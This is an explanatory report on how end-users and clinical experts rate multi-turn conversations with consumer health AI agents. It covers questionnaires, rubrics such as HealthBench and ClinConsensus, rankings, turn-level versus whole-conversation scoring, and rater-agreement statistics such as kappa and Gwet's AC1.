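# Evaluating a consumer health AI agent with end-user and clinical-expert ratings of multi-turn conversations

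## What is judged, and by whom

A consumer health agent is an AI system that talks with people about their own health. It runs on a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, and some versions can also read the person's medical records or smartwatch data. People ask it why their throat itches, what a cholesterol result means, how to sleep better, or what to bring up with their doctor.

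In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, Google researchers Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,370 consumer queries from web search, the Gemini chatbot and Fitbit's user forum, along with 555 survey responses. They identified four kinds of need: general health knowledge, questions about one's own data, wellness advice, and symptoms. Commercial products now address much of this range. In *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, Xie, Liu and Liu (2026) cite OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which began its rollout in January 2026, and Fitbit's AI coach, which entered public preview in October 2025. They rank uses by risk, with sleep tips and preparation for medical visits near the bottom and medication advice near the top, and note that one session can include uses at several levels of risk. An evaluator may therefore have to judge both sleep advice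 and an answer about drug doses in the same session.

A June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults found that 34% of US adults use AI chatbots for at least one health reason (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

End-users and experts judge conversations of several turns, where a turn is one user message and the agent's reply. An end-user is a lay person who uses the agent or judges it from the position of a potential user. An expert is a health professional, and the profession matters because a physician and a health coach have different training and will look for different faults.

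### History

Researchers first tested language models on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and counted the right answers. In 2023 people began to rate individual free-text answers. Clinicians and lay people rated those of Google's Med-PaLM. A study by Ayers and colleagues that year compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 patient questions from Reddit with physicians' answers. Its raters, all licensed health professionals, preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, according to the summary in *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* later repeated the comparison with a large online sample of lay raters, who reached a similar verdict. Researchers began to evaluate whole conversations in 2024. Trained actors played the patients at first, as Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) recount in *SymptomAI*.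 Studies from 2025 and 2026, including *SymptomAI*, have used people with real health questions instead of actors.

### Why a conversation is harder to judge than one answer

A rater can judge a single answer against a fixed question, but in a conversation the question can change from turn to turn. *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists eight ways in which coaching conversations differ from the usual test tasks, among them goals that start out vague and change along the way, needs the user never states, and the lack of any single correct answer. Suppose a man asks for a plan to sleep longer. In the third turn he mentions that he works nights, and in the fifth he reveals that his real worry is falling asleep at the wheel. The agent's first piece of advice was sensible given what he had said by then, but it was wrong for him, and the rater has to decide whether to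 mark it down.

Users commonly give relevant context late in a conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave people written medical scenarios to discuss with a chatbot and then read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message held only part of the relevant information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Users are hardly to blame, because clinicians learn to take a history, whereas lay people often do not know which details matter. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, therefore designed an agent that asks for those details.

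Missing context is also a problem for the judges. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed a large set of physicians' grades of AI health answers. The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when the material lacked context or used ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

Timing also matters. Heydari and colleagues note that advice given too early can seem dismissive, and endless questions without advice frustrate people. The right amount of questioning seems to depend on the setting. Participants interviewed by Sayres and colleagues valued an agent's questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns, but Srinivas and colleagues found that coaching agents that mostly asked questions lowered engagement and satisfaction. An answer key can't specify the right turn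 in advance, so a test that looked only at the reply in turn three would misjudge some good agents and some bad ones. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) gives the example of a patient with abdominal pain. The agent should always find out where it hurts, but the right moment to ask varies between conversations.

An early omission is hard to notice. If the agent never asks about other medicines, it gives all its later advice as if the user takes none, yet the conversation can still read as careful and consistent. A conversation can also start well and get worse. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the chatbot began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. A rater who scores such a conversation as a whole has to decide whether to judge it by its best moment, its last one, or what the user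 is likely to have taken away.

Multi-turn conversations are difficult to compare. Two agents that receive the same opening message will ask different questions and get different answers, so by the fourth turn the rater is comparing conversations that contain different information.

### Three things a study can measure

Studies of consumer health AI agents measure how the user experienced the conversation, how well it met professional standards, or what the user understood and did afterwards. A conversation can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another, and no group of raters can judge all three well.

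Experience covers whether the user felt understood, found the agent helpful and would come back. Only the person who held the conversation can report this directly. In a typical example, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), people with an upcoming medical appointment completed a five-item survey that included how prepared they felt and how satisfied they were with the tool. Feeling prepared is an experience rather than an outcome, since a person can feel ready for an appointment and then forget the one question that mattered. The Pew survey has the same limit. In it, 95% of people who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful, which is very weak evidence about whether it was correct.

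In a symptom conversation, professional quality means that the advice was safe and the agent asked what a competent clinician would ask. In coaching, it means that the agent used sound methods for changing habits. End-users are less able to judge this kind of quality. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, Xu and Heydari (2025) argue that users can judge their own satisfaction well but may not recognise whether an agent is applying coaching techniques correctly, so they brought in health coaches. End-users assessed the conversational experience, progress towards goals and motivational support, while the coaching experts assessed adherence to professional principles, the quality of the recommendations and the agent's credibility.

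Experts also have a blind spot, because they know only what the user typed. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the three primary care physicians saw the conversation and its summary but had no other information about the patient. A physician in that position can notice that the agent never asked about blood thinners, but cannot tell whether the patient takes any.

Neither kind of rating measures what the user understood or did, so a study has to collect this information separately. Bean and colleagues asked participants after the chat to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions they had in mind. They scored these replies against physicians' answers and found that the models' good results on exam questions did not carry over to the people using them. Tan and colleagues sent a follow-up survey after 14 days, but only 59 of the 95 people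 who answered had seen a clinician by then. Breda and colleagues asked participants what diagnosis a health professional had given them.

The evidence so far gives little support for substituting one of these measures for another. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between users' survey answers and physicians' ratings of the same conversations. Experts sometimes give higher ratings than users. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's diagnostic system AMIE in a primary care clinic. Clinicians and patients rated the same conversations on some of the same criteria, and the clinicians tended to be more positive.

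Researchers commonly pay little attention to which raters can judge which qualities. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated the output of language models in health care. In 51 of them, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Only nine used a panel that mixed clinicians with other people, such as patients or students. Some studies had clinicians score how comprehensible or empathetic an answer was, which Yang and colleagues regard as a poor match between rater and question.

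### The main design choices

A first-person rating comes from the person who held the conversation, while a transcript rating comes from someone who only read it. Experts nearly always give transcript ratings, but lay people can give either, so the phrase "end-user evaluation" is ambiguous. Heydari and colleagues use it for both. In one of their studies, 31 people rated agents they had just talked to. In another, 20 people rated conversations they had only read, after studying the supposed user's background so that they could judge from that person's perspective. Readers miss some of what users experience. The complete agent in the second study took about 205 seconds on average to respond, but the raters did not have to wait. The researchers chose this set-up partly to keep response times from influencing the ratings, which is reasonable when the aim is to compare content, but it means that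 the scores don't reflect how the delay would affect users.

The conversations in that study came from a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the person talking to the agent. It worked from a persona, a written profile with health data, a background story and goals. Simulated users are cheap, and the same persona can talk to three agents in a row without fatigue or any memory of the earlier conversations. However, they lack the human habit of leaving things out. Bean and colleagues reran their experiment with simulated users and found that the results predicted those of real participants weakly or not at all. Patient actors fall somewhere between simulated users and real participants, since they are people following a script.

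Real users can ask their own health questions or work from scenarios assigned by the researchers. An assigned scenario has a known right answer, and nobody's health depends on the result, but it lacks the worry and private knowledge that people bring to their own symptoms. When people ask about their own symptoms, the right answer is usually unknown. Of the 13,917 people who discussed their symptoms in the study by Breda and colleagues, 1,228 (about 9%) could report a diagnosis from a health professional. Srinivas and colleagues used an approach between the two, in which participants picked whichever of 33 scenarios suited their interests, began with its fixed opening sentence and then continued freely.

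Researchers also have to choose between absolute scores and comparisons. Absolute scores rate each agent on a scale, often from 1 to 5, and tend to cluster near the top. The physicians in the study by Tan and colleagues gave favourable safety ratings to more than 90% of sessions with every type of agent, which left little room to tell the agents apart. With a ranking, raters have to choose between agents, but the result doesn't show whether the preferred agent is good. Many studies collect both. Where each person tries several agents, as in the work of Sayres and colleagues, differences between people cancel out, but users have already practised explaining the problem by the second conversation. Randomising the order spreads that effect evenly over the agents. Tan and colleagues avoided it by randomly assigning each participant to one agent, which requires many more participants.

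Blinding means that raters do not know which system, or which author, they are judging. The case for it is strong because participants in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* found answers more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was. Chatbot answers under a physician's name received the highest empathy ratings. Blinding has limits in a live conversation. Sayres and colleagues kept the identity of their two systems from participants, but only one system showed its current best answer in a separate column, so participants could see that the products were different even without knowing which one the researchers had built.

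The main studies combine these choices in different ways.

| Study | Who talked with the agent | Health question | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | 31 volunteers | Picked from 33 scenarios | The volunteers (first-person); health experts (transcript) |
| Heydari and colleagues, complete agent | Simulated users with 50 personas | Part of the persona | 20 lay people and 5 health coaching experts (all transcript) |
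| Sayres and colleagues, final study | 130 people | Their own | The participants (first-person) |
| Tan and colleagues | 802 people | Their own coming appointment | The participants (first-person); 3 primary care physicians (transcript) |
| *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* | Patients of a primary care clinic | Their own | The patients (first-person); clinicians |
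| Breda and colleagues | 13,917 Fitbit users | Their own symptoms | 3 family physicians (transcript), with reported diagnoses as a check |
| Bean and colleagues | Three of the four groups in a sample of 1,298 people (the fourth, a control group, used sources of its own choice, mostly internet search) | Assigned, from ten scenarios | Researchers, who scored the participants' decisions against physicians' answers |

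## Questionnaires, rubrics and rankings

Raters can grade a conversation on a scale, check it against a list of criteria, or rank it against conversations with other agents. The format greatly affects the result. In an invented example, a woman tells a consumer health agent that she sleeps badly and, two turns later, that her chest feels tight when she climbs stairs. Tightness that comes on with effort can be a sign of heart disease, so she should see a doctor promptly. The agent asks when the tightness began, tells her in plain and friendly words that the cause is stress, and returns to her bedtime routine. She might well give the agent full marks for warmth, but the same conversation could score 2 points out of 16 on a physician's rubric.

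### Likert items

A Likert item is a statement or question that the rater answers on an ordered scale, usually from 1 to 5. It suits qualities that come in degrees and depend on the whole conversation, such as warmth or trust. In the coaching study by Heydari and colleagues, for example, users marked how far they agreed that "the agent handled my feedback well". One statement was worded negatively ("The agent failed to recognise a lot of my inputs"), which helps to identify raters who give every item the same score. The analyst must reverse that item's scores before averaging, so that a 5 counts as a 1.

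The main weakness of 1-to-5 rating scales is that the numbers have no fixed meaning. One person may give a 4 where another would give a 3, and an average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be how people use the scale. Percentages also depend on how the ratings are converted. A mean of 3.6 becomes 72% if the analyst divides by 5, but 65% if 1 counts as 0% and 5 as 100%.

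Written descriptions of each point on a scale leave less to the rater's own interpretation. Heydari and colleagues wrote them for the evaluation of their complete agent. On the item about confidence, 1 means that the conversation undermined the rater's confidence, 2 that it had little or no positive effect, and 3 that it raised confidence slightly. These descriptions make the midpoint mildly positive, so an average of 3 on this item is not a neutral result.

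Some items combine several qualities. Users in the coaching study rated whether the agent's responses were "useful, appropriate and informative". The woman in the example got useful advice about sleep but inappropriate advice about her chest, and a rater can't report both with a single number.

### Yes/no criteria

A yes/no criterion covers one specific thing, such as whether the agent asked when the chest tightness began. Two raters who would disagree over a 3 or a 4 can usually agree on a yes or no by checking the transcript. A developer can also see what to fix from a result like "the agent asked in 60% of conversations", but not from an average score of 3.4.

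Mallinar and colleagues (2025) found that precise yes/no questions raised agreement between raters and took less time than Likert items. Two later Google studies adopted the approach. In one, Heydari and colleagues had 17 lay people judge single answers to health questions, and their agreement was good (a kappa of at least 0.684, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the study did not ask the same questions in Likert form, so we can't tell from that figure how much the yes/no format contributed.

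The other study, *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025), did compare formats. It measured agreement among lay raters with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 and 1 mean the same as they do for kappa. The median was 0.28 for yes/no questions and 0.21 for Likert items, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Written guidelines had a far larger effect, raising the median from 0.05 to 0.75. Together, the findings suggest that the precision of the question matters more than the number of possible answers. A vague question such as "Was the agent helpful?" is probably no better with yes/no answers than with a five-point scale.

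Winslow and colleagues say guidelines should define each term and show an example of a good and a bad reply. They also let raters comment when an answer was ambiguous. Examples need some care. The health coaches who worked with Heydari and colleagues wrote sample replies for the two ends of several scales. On the scale for gathering key information succinctly, the top-scoring sample takes five sentences to reach its one question, while the lowest-scoring sample is a remark and two short questions, so a rater could learn that longer replies are better.

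Yes/no criteria fail in other ways too. They don't measure how well an agent does something, so a perfunctory question counts as much as a thoughtful one. They also can't distinguish between agents that all meet them. In the single-answer study, for example, both systems scored about 98% on relevance. And a list covers only what its author foresaw. If nobody expected chest symptoms in a conversation about sleep, an agent could pass every criterion on sleep and still leave the woman with the wrong idea.

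### Questionnaires from other fields

Researchers have mostly borrowed user questionnaires from chatbot design, psychotherapy and medicine. Heydari and colleagues drew on three of these questionnaires and on items about goal setting, and adapted the wording to an agent.

The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire covers how easy and pleasant a chatbot is to use. Its items include "The agent was welcoming during initial setup" and "The agent understood my preferences and barriers". It is the most general of the three and would suit a bank's chatbot as well as a health agent.

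The Working Alliance Inventory comes from psychotherapy, where it measures how well client and therapist work together. The full inventory covers agreement on goals, agreement on methods, and the personal bond. Heydari and colleagues had users rate four statements from an adapted version, such as "the conversation gives me new ways of looking at my problem". These statements concern only goals and methods, so the study's "working alliance" score leaves out the bond.

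The Client Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing measures the client's view of a counselling style in which the counsellor draws out the person's own reasons for change. A sample item is "The agent helped me explore the motivation behind my goal". The questionnaire suits coaching on exercise or diet, but it would be a poor choice for the chest-tightness conversation because the woman needs to hear that she should see a doctor, whatever her motivation.

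The fourth instrument for users is the patient questionnaire of the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK. Patients rate how good the doctor was at things such as listening, putting them at ease and explaining their condition, and say whether they would be happy to see that doctor again. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* used the full questionnaire with patients who had chatted with the AMIE system.

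Clinicians have their own consultation scales. PACES (Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills) comes from a UK examination for physicians, in which an examiner grades, among other things, whether the candidate noticed and addressed the patient's concerns and looked after the patient's comfort, safety and dignity. PCCBP (Patient-Centered Communication Best Practices) lists what good communication with patients involves, including building the relationship, gathering information and responding to emotions. Patients in the AMIE clinic study received two parts of PACES, on managing concerns and maintaining welfare, and the PCCBP part on the relationship. This selection is sensible because patients can judge these parts themselves.

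Borrowed questionnaires let researchers compare results with earlier work and use wording that others have already tested. Researchers lose much of that advantage when they pick four of many items and replace "my therapist" with "the agent". Therapists build an alliance over weeks, whereas a user may have used the agent for only fifteen minutes. A shortened, reworded scale is in effect a new questionnaire, and researchers should check again whether its items are consistent with one another.

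### SHARP

None of these instruments was written for smartwatch data. Winslow and colleagues developed a set of principles for that purpose, called SHARP (safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization). They did so for Fitbit's Insights explorer, an experimental chat feature that answered questions about users' sleep, activity and heart data.

SHARP combines rating scales with yes/no questions. Raters grade helpfulness on a five-point scale from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful". Most items on accuracy and personalization are yes/no questions, such as whether the reply extracts and uses the stored personal data correctly, which raters can judge only if they can see those data. An analyst can't simply count the yeses, because "yes" is favorable for the item on data use but unfavorable for the item on whether the agent misunderstood the query.

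The safety items are the most useful part for other evaluators. The rater assumes that the user believes the reply and acts on it, then grades how severe the resulting harm would be, how likely it is, and the overall risk, from "innocuous" to "severely harmful". In the example, the rater imagines the woman accepting the stress explanation and putting off a visit to the doctor. The harm might be unlikely but very severe. Separate items let the rater record both judgments, whereas a single safety question would leave each rater to weigh them privately.

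Fifteen clinical raters, who were physicians and scientists, graded safety and agreement with medical consensus. Eighteen lay raters graded helpfulness, relevance, personalization and the parts of accuracy that need no clinical training. The lay raters did not grade safety, because Winslow and colleagues thought it required specialist knowledge.

SHARP includes one measure that requires a multi-turn conversation, error recovery, which is the number of turns the agent needs to correct a mistake or misunderstanding. But the published questions for raters omit it and focus on the individual response.

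### Weighted rubrics and HealthBench

A plain checklist counts every criterion equally, while a weighted rubric assigns points to each one, with negative points for harmful behaviour. The best-known example in health is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria. Language models generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers or from common health searches.

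Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the scoring rule. Every criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The grader adds up the points of all criteria that apply to the reply, including the negative ones, and divides by the sum of the positive points only:

score = points earned ÷ positive points available

Scores below 0 become 0. A reply that meets every positive criterion and triggers no negative one scores 1. The word "met" can confuse raters, because an agent "meets" a negative criterion by doing the harmful thing it describes.

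For the woman with chest tightness, a physician might write four criteria:

- +8: urges prompt medical assessment
- +5: asks when the tightness began
- +3: uses plain language
- −6: blames stress without checking anything else

The positive points add up to 16. The agent in the example triggers all but the first criterion, so it earns 5 + 3 − 6 = 2 points and scores 2/16, or about 0.13. Other agents would score as follows.

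| What the agent does | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks when it began, in plain language, and blames stress | 5 + 3 − 6 = 2 | 0.13 |
| Urges prompt assessment in medical jargon and does nothing else | 8 | 0.50 |
| Asks when it began, in plain language, without urging assessment or blaming stress | 5 + 3 = 8 | 0.50 |
| Ignores the chest tightness and uses jargon | 0 | 0 |
| Blames stress, in jargon, and does nothing else | −6 | 0 |

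The rubric measures something that the woman's rating for warmth misses, but it also has problems. The agent that sends her to a doctor gets the same score as the one that merely asks a question in plain words, because points on less important criteria can make up for failing the essential one. The last two agents also tie because scores cannot go below 0, even though one ignored the symptom and the other explained it away, which is arguably worse.

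The cut-off can also erase differences between whole systems. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trained fairly small open models and tested them on the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations. The official score was 0 for almost every training method, so the researchers had to report a second score without the cut-off. Anyone adapting the rule would benefit from keeping the scores without the cut-off too.

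The weights are a matter of judgement. If the physician had set the first criterion at +10 and the last at −10, the original agent would have earned −2 of 18 points and scored 0. Rescoring the conversations with somewhat different weights shows whether the agents' ranking depends on the weights. For a criterion as important as the first one here, a separate pass-or-fail judgement is safer than a large weight. Physicians may also disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion.

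HealthBench supplies a conversation that ends with a user's message and grades only the agent's reply to that message. A later version of *MEDIC* (2024), a framework for testing clinical language models, reprints the instructions for the language model that does the grading, which include "score the last turn". An agent that asks when the tightness began earns 5 points, but the woman never answers, so the test can't show whether the agent would have used her answer. Because the earlier replies are already written, HealthBench measures how well an agent continues a conversation that someone else started. It can't show whether the agent would have got the woman to mention her chest tightness in the first place.

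One rule in those instructions is worth copying for human raters. A reply meets a criterion with several parts only if it satisfies all of them, but it doesn't have to include every item in a list that begins with "such as" or "for example". Without this rule, raters will disagree about whether a reply must include every item on such a list.

### A threshold for coverage

In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) object to scores that reward scattered partial success, because an answer can earn points for courtesy and disclaimers while missing the medical substance. As evidence, they report that 11 language models met general criteria of this kind 60.2% of the time, but case-specific criteria only 38.8% of the time.

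ClinConsensus has 2,500 cases from Chinese clinical practice, 1,004 of them written from the position of patients, relatives or other lay people. Each case has exactly 30 yes/no criteria, against a median of 11 in HealthBench, and all of them count equally. An answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit. From there on the credit rises in equal steps:

score = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or 0 if the answer meets 9 or fewer

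Under the threshold rule, an answer that meets 10 of the 30 criteria scores about 5%, one that meets 20 scores 52%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored only 32.9%.

Zheng and colleagues based the threshold of 10 criteria on physicians' performance. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded them. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, but the median was 9, so at least half of them would have received no credit. A short answer that is right on the main point may well meet few of 30 criteria. Zheng and colleagues describe the threshold as an anchor for comparison and warn against reading it as a standard of clinical safety.

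A threshold penalises answers that meet too few criteria, but it doesn't account for which criteria they miss. With equal weights, an agent could score well by meeting 20 criteria on sleep while failing the one about seeing a doctor. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. ClinConsensus also tests only single answers, so it is even further than HealthBench from testing a whole conversation.

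Both benchmarks depend on criteria written for a known case. This approach takes a lot of physician time (8 to 16 hours per case in ClinConsensus, plus review), and it works only if the evaluator knows in advance what the conversation will be about. Studies with scripted users can meet that condition. When people bring their own health questions, physicians must either write the criteria after reading the conversation, ideally without knowing which agent produced it, or use general criteria.

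The 73 general criteria that Zheng and colleagues gave their physicians are a reasonable place to start. One is whether self-care advice comes with a clear point at which to seek help. Some conditional criteria are also useful, such as "if the user mentions a warning sign, the agent says how soon to get it checked", with "not applicable" as a third answer. Other items on the list can't be judged from a transcript, such as whether the developer has a mechanism for correcting systematic errors.

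### Rankings

A ranking question can cover a single quality, as when Heydari and colleagues asked, "Which agent best demonstrated empathy and active listening?" Rankings separate agents whose scores cluster near the top. They also remove the effect of differences between generous and strict raters, because even a generous rater has to put one agent first.

A ranking alone should never decide whether an agent is safe, because one of three agents comes first even if all of them blame stress for the woman's chest tightness. The meaning of a result also depends on the number of agents, since a first-place share of 49% is close to chance with two agents but well above it with three.

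Rankings can also differ from scores given by the same people. Users in the coaching study scored the specialised coach slightly higher than its rival for building confidence, yet ranked it above the rival for encouragement only 48.4% of the time. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance, so the results don't really contradict each other, but reporting only one would make the comparison seem more conclusive than the data justify.

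To rank several agents, raters have to remember their conversations with each one. Heydari and colleagues told participants to leave the chat windows open so that they could look back, and to give each agent the same amount of detail about themselves. They also had raters score each agent before ranking them all, which is good practice because the scores then reflect a fresh impression. Adding more ranking questions provides limited extra evidence. A rater who likes one agent will tend to rank it first for empathy, credibility and everything else, so the answers to nine such questions aren't nine independent findings.

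### Writing items for users and experts

A study comparing how users and experts judge the same conversation needs to give both groups the same items, because a gap between their ratings may otherwise come from the wording. Heydari and colleagues changed only the pronouns. Users rated "The agent handled my feedback well", and the health coaches rated "The agent handled the user's feedback well".

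Giving users and experts the same items works for things both groups can observe, but less well for feelings. The user knows whether "the agent helped the user feel confident", while the expert coach has to guess, so their answers measure different things. The same problem arises when lay people rate a transcript as if they were the user. In the evaluation of the complete agent, lay readers judged how the agent had handled "my feedback", although the feedback came from a simulated user. Items about behaviour are better for experts, for example whether the agent pointed out something the user had already managed to do.

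Different items make sense where each group knows something that the other doesn't. For the chest-tightness conversation, a set might look like this.

| What it covers | Item for the user | Item for the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the symptom (matched) | The agent responded to what I said about my chest. | The agent responded to what the user said about her chest. |
| Tone | I felt comfortable telling the agent about my symptoms. | The agent's tone suited the seriousness of the symptom. |
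| Urgency | I know how soon I should see a doctor. | The agent gave a time frame that fits the symptom. |
| Questions | The agent let me explain what was bothering me. | The agent asked when the tightness began. |

The third row is the most informative. If an agent gives the wrong time frame for seeing a doctor, a user who is sure how soon to go is worse off than one who is still unsure. Averaging the two answers would hide the conversations an evaluator most needs to find, so the scores should stay separate.

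Tone appears in both columns because experts evidently regard warmth as part of professional quality. In *Towards a Domain Expert Evaluation Framework for Conversational Search in Healthcare*, Degachi, Dhar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 practitioners in the Netherlands, including general practitioners, psychologists and a nutritionist, about what they would want to assess. The practitioners named accuracy, relevance, completeness, empathy, trustworthiness, fluency and whether the agent asks for missing context. Physicians therefore rate whether the agent's tone was appropriate, and users rate its effect.

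The instructions given to raters also help determine what their ratings measure. Heydari and colleagues told their experts to disregard small numerical differences between agents and to ignore formatting. This keeps attention on the conversation, but it also means that a high expert score in that study is not evidence that the agent calculated the user's average sleep correctly.

### Scoring a turn, a step and a whole conversation

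A rater who scores a single turn judges the reply by what the user had said up to that point. The agent's first reply about sleep hygiene may deserve full marks, because the woman had not yet mentioned her chest. Raters should read the turns in order and score each before they see the next, since it is hard to ignore what one already knows. Raters can also score individual sentences, and *CQA-Eval* (2025) compared such scores with ratings of whole clinical answers. Sentence scores help to locate a false statement, but they don't locate an omission, which is the worst fault in the example, because the missing content has no sentence to score.

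A step is something the agent has to do at some point in the conversation, in any turn. Asking when the chest tightness began and urging an assessment are both steps. A yes/no criterion suits steps best, and raters should also record the turn in which the agent took the step. If the order matters, the criterion should include it, as in "asked when the tightness began before suggesting a cause". The denominator should contain only conversations in which the step was necessary, so that the agent doesn't get credit for handling chest pain well in conversations where nobody had any.

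Whole-conversation scores are suitable for measuring the user's experience, the overall quality and the advice the user was left with. They should not simply be the average of the turn scores. If an agent gets a 5 for each of nine turns about sleep and a 1 for the turn about chest symptoms, the average is 4.6, and more turns scored 5 would raise it further. Reporting the share of conversations with at least one serious failure keeps high-scoring turns from hiding the failure. Longer conversations have more chances to fail, so the report should also give their length.

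Suppose the agent blames stress, then corrects itself three turns later and tells the woman to have her chest checked this week. The reply about stress keeps its low score as a turn. The agent has now urged an assessment, though late, and error recovery took three turns. A grader who looked only at the last reply would see sound advice and miss both the earlier error and the risk that the woman may have stopped reading before the correction.

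## How far raters agree, and how many are needed

Two physicians can score the same conversation with the same rubric and still disagree. If they often do, one physician's score depends on who gave it as well as on what the agent did. Evaluators therefore have several people rate the same conversations and measure how far they agree, which helps them decide how many raters and conversations a study needs.

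### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of conversations on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. If two raters each labeled a random 90% of conversations safe and the rest unsafe, they would agree on about 82% of all conversations.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

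Suppose one rater says yes to a share p₁ of the conversations and the other to a share p₂. Chance agreement is the probability that both would say yes, plus the probability that both would say no, if they handed out their answers at random:

chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Besides running from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), kappa can fall below 0, when the raters agree less often than chance would predict.

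Cohen's kappa works for only two raters, but Fleiss' kappa allows more. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each conversation and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group used each answer. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, point out that Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every conversation and ignores the order of the answers, so ratings of 4 and 5 count as much disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5.

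Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On the most popular scale, by Landis and Koch, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these limits were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. These labels also don't show how much kappa depends on the mix of cases, which is a serious problem in safety ratings.

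### When nearly every conversation is safe

Suppose two clinicians judge the same 100 conversations.

| | Clinician B: safe | Clinician B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: safe | 92 | 4 |
| Clinician A: unsafe | 3 | 1 |

The two clinicians agree on 93 of the 100 conversations. Clinician A calls 96 safe and clinician B calls 95 safe, so chance agreement is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.914. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914), or about 0.19, which is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale. Kappa is low because agreement can exceed chance by at most 8.6 percentage points, and the seven disagreements remove 7 of those points. If the clinicians had agreed on 47 safe and 46 unsafe conversations and disagreed on the same seven, kappa would have been 0.86.

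Gwet's AC1 is less sensitive to this imbalance. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average share of yeses from the two raters

Here q is 0.955, so chance agreement is only about 0.086 and AC1 is about 0.92. The formula assumes that raters agree by luck only when they are unsure and guess, and that they seldom guess when almost every case is obvious. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) had pairs of clinicians diagnose personality disorders in 67 patients. One pair agreed on nine of ten patients about dependent personality disorder, but kappa was 0 because one of the two clinicians had answered "no" every time. AC1 was 0.89. The researchers recommend AC1, although one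 of them, Gwet, devised it.

The low kappa in the safety example is still informative, because the two clinicians agreed on only one of the eight conversations that either of them called unsafe. That should worry an evaluator who wants to find unsafe conversations, and an AC1 of 0.92 doesn't show it. A more direct measure is agreement on the unsafe category alone, which is twice the number of conversations both called unsafe divided by the total number of "unsafe" verdicts, or 2 ÷ 9 = 22%. The same calculation for the safe category gives 96%. It is probably best to publish the two-by-two table with kappa and AC1 beside it. Geijer and colleagues also warn against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, because its values do not mean the same as kappa's.

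This kind of imbalance is common. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people scored the quality of multi-turn conversations. On one item, 97% of their scores were identical, but kappa was −0.01 because nearly every conversation got full marks. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, reports both kappa and AC1. The two were almost equal (0.61 and 0.62) on de-escalation, where slightly under half of the verdicts were positive. They differed widely on criteria that nearly every reply met or nearly every reply failed.

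The three clinicians in DistressBench reached a Fleiss kappa of about 0.64 on criteria for the final turn. When they judged each turn of the same conversations, kappa was only about 0.03 for whether the turn was safe and 0.05 for whether it was fit to send. The researchers withdrew the turn-by-turn labels. If most turns were harmless, that imbalance may explain part of the drop, but a team that wants such labels should still test them on a small sample first.

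### Agreement on ordered scales

On a five-point scale, a rater who gives a 4 where a colleague gives a 5 has nearly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha can take this into account:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

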